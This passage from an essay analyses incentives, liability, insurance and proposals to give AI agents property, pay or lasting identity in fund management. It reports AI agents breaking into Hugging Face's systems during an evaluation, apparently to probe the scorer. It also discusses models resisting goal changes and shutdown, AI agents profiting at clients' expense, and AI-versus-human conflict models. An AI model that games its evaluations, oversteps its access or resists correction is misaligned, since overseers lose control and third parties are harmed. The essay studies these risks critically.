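Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose treating AI agents themselves as profit-seekers. They argue that providers want to maximize profit, and that AI agents are likely to pursue the same aim, either by design or because they absorb it in training. They acknowledge that this involves some "conflating" of AI agents with their providers.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, whose performance on complex tasks declined after two changes. The model began to adjust how long it reasoned, and Anthropic set its default effort to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen say these changes made Claude Code use less computation and raised Anthropic's profit.

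The example is much better evidence about the provider than about the AI agent, because Anthropic chose the settings and a model can stop thinking sooner without valuing the money this saves. The effect on profit also depends on how customers pay. Shorter reasoning saves the provider money when a subscriber pays a fixed price, but it also reduces the bill of a customer who pays by the token.

Other evidence shows that models can reason about incentives. Malenfant describes a 2025 study by Kirshner and others in which language models played both employer and worker. The models playing the employer preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought their choices closer to what economic theory predicts. But a model can understand a contract without wanting its provider to profit from it.

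Hadfield and Koh think the evidence on AI behavior is insufficient to treat AI agents as ordinary economic actors. They cite one study in which models' choices were consistent with maximizing expected utility and another that casts doubt on whether models have stable preferences. They also describe a model that, after researchers trained it to write insecure code, began suggesting that a user with marital problems hire an assassin, which nobody had trained it to do. If training can have such unpredictable effects, a provider cannot assume that it will instill the profit motive in an agent as intended.

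Paying by outcome can still give a profit-seeking provider a reason to use a better model or test it for longer, but it affects individual trades only through the AI agent's training, instructions or limits.

### Staking tokens on predictions

Numerai, a hedge fund company, applies incentives to the people who build its models. It gives outside contributors financial data, and they submit their models' predictions about stocks. A contributor can stake NMR, a digital token with a market price, on a model. Under Numerai's *Staking* rules, each stake stays locked until Numerai has finished scoring that round's predictions, which takes 60 days in its main tournament.

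For rounds from November 6, 2026, the contributor's return on each stake is

return = weighted score, limited to between −100 and +200 percent

A contributor who stakes 10 NMR gains 2 NMR with a score of 20 percent and loses 2 NMR with a score of −20 percent. Staking is optional, but the fund gives no weight to a model without a stake. Contributors can stake only on their own predictions.

Numerai destroys, or "burns", the tokens that contributors lose when their models do badly, so that neither the company nor anyone else collects them. The stake therefore does not compensate the hedge fund's investors, who bear the fund's whole loss if the predictions lead to a bad trade.

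Foster and Young's deposit could not keep out an unskilled manager without also deterring a skilled one. Numerai's stakes have an advantage over that deposit because contributors supply only predictions and the company makes the trades, so a contributor cannot fake a good record by secretly selling insurance against rare events. Contributors can also build a record without a stake, which lets them test their models before risking money.

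The limits on gains and losses bring back some of the reward for gambling. Suppose a risky model has an equal chance of scoring +150 or −150 percent. Under the earlier limits of 100 percent in each direction, it would break even on average. Under the new limits, it would gain 150 percent or lose 100, an average gain of 25 percent of the stake. Scores this extreme may be rare. Numerai reports that under an older system, the largest gains and losses in its main tournament were closer to 1 or 2 percent a round.

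Contributors who keep staking can offset a model's losses against its later gains before any tokens burn. If they stop, they take the outstanding loss immediately. A hedge fund manager below her high-water mark instead has an incentive to quit, because closing the fund frees her from having to earn back the loss.

Numerai announced in *NumerCon 2026* that AI agents can now do the research, submit predictions and place stakes themselves. The staked tokens still come from a wallet owned by a person or firm. If an AI agent's predictions fail, its owner loses the tokens and may retrain the agent or stop using it. The stake gives the owner a reason to supervise the agent, whether or not the agent cares about the balance.

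Numerai says its assets under management grew from $60 million to $450 million in three years, that its global equity fund returned 25.45 percent after fees in 2024, and that JPMorgan Asset Management secured the right to invest up to $500 million. Investors evidently find the approach credible, but these figures do not isolate the effect of staking from that of the data or the combined model.

### Liability in 2026

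When an AI agent causes harm, several firms may have contributed to it. One may have trained the model, another connected it to a trading account, and a third given it instructions. Kolt suggests allocating liability by how well each party could have prevented the harm and whether that party has the resources to repair it. A provider may have the safety tests and the money, while a deployer can more easily restrict what the agent does in a particular fund.

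Traditional agency law makes a principal's liability depend on how much control the principal has, so a firm might reduce its liability by supervising its AI agent less. Kolt prefers to build on the rule that principals are liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising those who act for them. California has partly limited firms' ability to avoid liability by pointing to their lack of control. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

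Plaintiffs may still have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. An agent given an instruction as broad as "make $1 million" could take many such actions.

The European Union's new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product and do not require victims to prove negligence. They apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. But they cover injury, property damage and data loss, so investors who lose only money would need to rely on contract law or other rules.

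Contracts often limit what a provider owes. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, cap its liability to a user at $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. If the example fund's management firm paid a provider $300,000 a year under a similar cap and the AI agent lost $30 million, the provider would owe at most 1 percent of the loss. It would have about as much at stake as a manager on the flat fee.

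### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance could pay investors when the firm cannot, but many general business policies may not cover harm from AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard insurance forms in the United States, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers omit harm arising from generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so a fund would look to professional liability insurance for trading errors. Some insurers have written AI exclusions for that too.

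Specialist insurers sell policies that cover AI failures up to a maximum payment. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Even the higher figure is only ten times the example fund's loss in year 2.

Insurers depend on their customers not all having accidents at once. If 1,000 firms use the same model, one fault could lead to 1,000 claims. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million at one company but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. A human manager's mistake is usually much easier to insure because it affects only her own clients.

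### After the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

OpenAI bore the consequences of the breach. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September, according to Axios, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company over the breach. A Senate inquiry can demand documents from OpenAI and question its executives, but it can't threaten the AI agents with anything they are known to value.

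The case is also evidence against treating AI agents as profit-seekers. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly meant to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. An AI agent that had acquired OpenAI's interest in profit would have had good reason to avoid an attack that exposed the company to a public investigation. OpenAI had a strong incentive to prevent the intrusion, but that incentive did not change the AI agents' behavior in time to prevent it.

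### When the firm cannot pay or cannot control the AI agent

A deployer may be much smaller than OpenAI. Suppose a new firm with $5 million in assets uses one AI agent to run 20 funds of $100 million each. If the same error costs every fund $30 million, the investors lose $600 million and can recover less than one cent per dollar, because the firm is judgment-proof for the rest. Its founders could also put the AI agent in a separate company with few assets, as private equity partners do with their carried interest.

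Before they sign, investors can ask for a deposit, proof of insurance or a guarantee from a richer parent company. These protections work for the losses the parties expect, but some losses would exceed any firm's resources. Hadfield and Koh cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which erased about $1 trillion of market value in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse. Prices mostly recovered the same day, but if they hadn't, no trading firm could have repaid the losses. A firm that expects to be bankrupt after losing $10 billion has no further financial reason to prevent a loss of $1 trillion.

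A firm that can pay still has to act on its incentive by changing the AI agent's behavior. The provider can retrain the model, but it may have no contract with the fund's investors, and its liability to the management firm may be capped. The management firm answers to the investors but usually cannot retrain a model it rents. It can limit borrowing, require a person to approve large trades, or switch the AI agent off if someone notices the problem before the money is lost.

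## Proposals to give AI agents assets of their own

When the firms behind an AI agent cannot pay for its mistakes or cannot control it, investors can turn only to the agent itself. Some researchers propose giving the agent property, a credible promise of pay or a lasting identity so that a contract could bind it.

### Rights to trade, own and sue

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them, as companies already can. The proposal concerns future systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. The argument requires these systems to respond to incentives, but they need not be conscious.

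Salib and Goldstein's proposal aims to prevent violent conflict, a purpose far removed from fund management. Under current law an AI system is its owner's property, and the owner has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from the owner's. A system that can plan therefore has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

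Threatening the AI system with penalties would add little, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A right not to be deleted is unreliable. It helps the AI system only by making people worse off, so the system would expect them to withdraw the right when it became a burden.

Trade benefits both sides. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time for its own use. Trading for computing time partly answers the objection that AI systems don't care about money, since they need computing power to pursue any goal. A court could award damages if one side broke a bargain of this size, but it could not enforce a promise not to attack, because there might be no courts left after a successful attack.

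In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein add that if the parties cared less about later gains, they would in general just need more trades. That is too optimistic. If each side values the next trade at a fraction δ of the current one, trading forever is worth

3 / (1 − δ)

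This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is lower, no number of trades is enough. Parties that trade every day meet this condition if they value next year's gains at about 80 percent of this year's or more, but parties that trade once a year would have to value them at more than 99.94 percent.

The trading must also have no fixed end date. Likewise, a high-water mark stops restraining a manager as a known end approaches. A provider that announces when it will retire an AI model creates such a date. Even without an end date, peace is only one of two stable outcomes in the game-theoretic model, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking first.

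An AI system with these rights would hold money and computing time, and people would run the banks, data centers and courts that protected these assets. Salib and Goldstein include the right to sue because otherwise anyone could extort an AI system's property by threatening to destroy the system. They cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of the merchants it arrested. Lenders could not recover their loans from the prisoners, and foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal.

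A later government could still tax away an AI agent's property. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would then lose the gains from trade with AI agents, and that few governments tax foreign companies into ruin even though those companies cannot vote.

This reply depends on people still having something to sell. Suppose a lawyer bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because the half hour is worth $500 to her. An AI system might hire people to maintain servers for the same reason, even if it could do the work better itself. But this fails if the workers use up a resource the system is short of. If that resource is energy, which people need to live, the system gains more by taking it than by hiring them.

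The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from studies of people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Nobody has tested the idea on AI systems, and the payoffs in the model are numbers made up to illustrate the argument.

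These rights would remove the legal obstacle for the investors in the example fund. The AI agent could sign the contract, keep its performance fee and owe a clawback, but it would still need a reason to care about the money.

### Paying a model to cooperate

Without waiting for a new law, a developer could promise to pay an AI system for cooperating. Finnveden and, in separate work, Stastny and colleagues (2025) have proposed such deals.

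Suppose a model has picked up a goal that its developer would object to. If it says nothing, it has a 5 percent chance of achieving something it values at 100 points. If it tells the developer, it gives up that chance for a payment worth 10 points. Telling is the better choice if the model thinks the developer is more than 50 percent likely to pay. For a modest payment, the developer learns something that testing might never have revealed.

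The model cannot own a bank account, so someone else has to hold the money. As with a manager's deferred bonus, it would be safer with a trustee than with the party that owes the payment. The developer could also spend the money as the model asks, for instance by giving it to a charity. The model would then not need to survive to be paid, provided it cares what happens after it is gone.

The harder problem is getting a model to believe the offer. A real offer and a researcher's test both reach a model as the same kind of text, and it cannot independently check who is making the promise. Most of the experiments described earlier offered models money that nobody intended to pay. If accounts of them end up in the training data of later models, those models will have good reason to doubt a genuine offer. Salib and Goldstein point out that people can currently break a bargain with an AI system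 without legal penalty, and that its owner can confiscate whatever it earns.

Greenblatt and Fish tried a small version of such a deal by offering a model compensation for stating its objections. Such a trial can show whether an offer changes what a model writes, but like the earlier experiments in which models picked paid tasks, it is much weaker evidence about what the model wants.

Paying for objections also gives a model a reason to invent them. The developer can limit this by paying only for claims it can check, such as a report of a hidden flaw in code, but then the model earns nothing for the objections that are hardest to verify.

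### An identity that lasts

An employee who expects to be at the same firm next year has a reason to work carefully now, even if nobody checks most of the work. Su wants to give AI agents a similar reason through software that keeps a permanent record of their identity, length of service and results.

The software compensates the AI agent with computing credits. Each task comes with a basic budget, plus a bonus once someone has verified the result. A further reserve is locked until the AI agent has completed a minimum number of reviews, which is a form of deferred compensation. The AI agent also earns authority in steps. At first it can only read files. With a good record it can draft documents, then send messages, then run programs. At the top level it can spend money or sign agreements, though a person must approve each action. A verified incident reduces its authority.

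Su's main theorem gives the weight an AI agent must put on the future to keep working carefully. Let u_H be what it earns from a careful task after costs and u_L what it earns from a careless one, and suppose that carelessness pays better today. Let δ be how much it values the next task's earnings relative to this one's. Careful work forever is worth u_H / (1 − δ). Su assumes that a careless AI agent earns u_L once and then nothing, because the principal stops paying bonuses. Careful work is therefore the better choice if

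δ ≥ (u_L − u_H) / u_L

Suppose careful work costs the AI agent $20 in credits and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while careless work costs nothing and succeeds 60 percent of the time. The agent receives a $50 bonus for each verified success. If the principal checks every result, careful work nets an average of $25 a task and careless work $30, so δ must be at least 0.17. If the principal checks only half, careful work nets $2.50 and careless work $15, so δ must be at least 0.83.

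Continuity of identity makes δ greater than zero. If the operator wipes the AI agent's memory and record after every task, the next bonus in effect goes to a new party. Su treats δ as something the operator can raise by preserving the agent's memory, record and account, and does not claim that the agent feels anything about its future.

However, the proof overstates the incentive that continuity provides. The principal stops paying after a verified failure, but careless work in the example still succeeds 60 percent of the time. Careful work also fails 10 percent of the time, so a diligent AI agent can lose its position through bad luck. The table compares Su's threshold with one that allows for this.

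| Results the principal checks | Minimum δ in Su's formula | Minimum δ allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Half | 0.83 | No δ is high enough |

Su presents a long relationship as a substitute for monitoring. In this example it can replace very little monitoring, because an AI agent whose work nobody checks rarely loses its position for carelessness. A larger bonus of $67 per success, with every result checked, is more effective because careful work then pays better immediately, even if the AI agent has no prospect of future work.

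Su has not tested the theorem in the conditions where it would matter, and calls that test the most important follow-up. In a computer simulation, removing the rewards for long service changed the return on resources by only 0.1 percent, because the bonuses were already large enough.

Su also reports that effort faded in simulated AI agents without a lasting contract, but the rate of fading was an input to the simulation. Su set the simplest agent's effort to decay with a time constant of 60 tasks, which implies a half-life of about 42 tasks, and then measured a half-life of 41.5. The experiment with real language models involved no actual pay.

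The credits would exist only as entries in software that the operator controls. The AI agent can see its balance and the terms of its bonus because the software includes them in its instructions, but it has no legal recourse if the operator deletes them. Su considers the operator's ability to reset the AI agent at any time without negotiating to be a safety feature. But that ability also makes the locked reserve less credible, since an AI agent that expects a reset has no reason to work towards a reward it would never collect.

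### A conflict of interest

All these schemes would give an AI agent its own resources, which could set its interests against its client's. An AI agent that owns nothing has no account of its own to enrich at the client's expense. In American law, an agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Loyalty is already one of the problems Kolt identifies with AI agents.

Suppose the AI agent that runs the $90 million fund has saved $1 million and invested it in a small computing company. If the agent makes the fund buy enough of the company's shares to push the price up by 2 percent, the agent gains $20,000, whether or not the purchase is good for the investors. Human managers face this temptation too, which is why regulators examine how managers divide trades between their clients and themselves.

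Salib and Goldstein consider conflicting interests normal. Buyers and sellers also want different things, and a contract gives each a reason to do what the other wants. They would attach duties to the AI system's rights, for example by refusing to recognize its property if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. They would also deny it a general right to privacy. An investor could then inspect all of its accounts, while most human fund managers would not allow this for their own.

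This is a good answer only for an AI system that already has goals of its own, because taking away its property would not remove the conflict. An AI agent that follows instructions and wants nothing for itself may be incompetent or easily misled, but investors would create a conflict of interest by giving it savings and training it to value them.

### A reason to resist being stopped

An AI agent that expects future pay loses that pay if someone shuts it down. In the example with a $50 bonus and every result checked, suppose the agent puts a weight of 0.9 on each following task. Allowing for the chance of failure, its position is worth about $132 to it, more than five times what it earns from a single task. The agent is careful because it could lose this value by failing, but it would also lose it in a shutdown.

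Su accepts the point and warns that a capable AI agent could learn to protect its own continuation. As safeguards, Su proposes limiting the agent's authority until it has earned trust, checking its work unpredictably and keeping it easy to reset. Su adds that the agent's willingness to accept correction has to come from its objective, because the payment scheme cannot supply it.

The operator could pay the AI agent $132 when shutting it down, which would remove the agent's financial reason to resist. But if the operator paid full compensation after every shutdown, the threat of shutdown would give the agent no financial reason to avoid bad work. The operator would have to pay after a blameless shutdown and withhold the money after misconduct, and the agent would have to trust the operator to distinguish between them.

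According to Salib and Goldstein, existing models already resist attempts in tests to change their goals. A system with long-term goals cannot achieve them once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist whether or not anyone pays it. Salib and Goldstein argue that property gives it something to lose by resisting. This argument also depends on the system having such goals before anyone offers it property.

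### The surplus that pay leaves behind

A party with nothing to lose is expensive to motivate. In the earlier example of deferred pay, the investor had to offer the manager a bonus worth $300,000 to get her to take care, although doing so cost her only $200,000. Economists call the extra $100,000 an agency rent, the amount a party earns beyond the minimum it would accept to do the job.

An AI agent that works for bonuses would also earn rents. In the last example, the principal has to pay the agent about $67 per success to make it careful without relying on its future. The agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, so it receives $60 on average for work that costs it $20, and keeps $40. If a provider's AI agents did a million such tasks a day, they would accumulate $40 million a day.

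Competition would not necessarily remove the surplus. A rival AI agent could offer to work for a smaller bonus, but it would then have less reason to be careful, so the principal should turn the offer down. If the principal could see whether the AI agent took care, $20 would be enough and there would be no surplus.

The AI agent's own savings could also reduce what the principal has to pay it. Once the agent has saved $40, which it can earn from one successful task, the principal can pay it $26.67 for a success and charge it $40 for a failure. The gap between success and failure is still about $67, so the agent is just as careful, but its average pay falls to $20. If a task could lose $30 million, however, the agent would have to become rich before its own money could deter such a loss.

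Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence at people's expense. The economist Robin Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency rents, and argued that the burden of argument falls on anyone who expects AI to differ so much from the cases economists have studied. Christiano does not think his scenario needs unusually large rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary ones, accumulate them and use them later.

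Economic theory cannot settle this disagreement yet. Its models can be used to estimate the rent in a particular job, but they don't cover what the recipient does with the money afterwards. They also usually assume that courts enforce the contract and that the principal knows everything the other party could do, and they rarely include a principal who understands less than the party she hires. Hanson replies that this kind of criticism applies to any theory, and that simple models are often useful.

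If training has already made an AI agent careful, the agent doesn't need a bonus, so it earns no rent. A developer with a good enough training method could therefore avoid the transfer of wealth, which is a cost of using pay to motivate AI systems.

Salib and Goldstein agree that AI systems could use their wealth to buy computing power, influence or even weapons, but they argue that peace is still possible. In their example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect to get 40 percent of the original resources by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40 percent.

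Suppose growing wealth raises the AI systems' chance of winning to 90 percent. Fighting is now worth 72 percent to them and 8 percent to people. Both sides still prefer a peaceful split, but the AI systems will accept only one that leaves people with less than 28 percent, down from 60 percent when the two sides were evenly matched. Salib and Goldstein concede that if an AI system were powerful enough to win at almost no cost, neither the damage of war nor the gains from trade would give it a reason to keep the peace.
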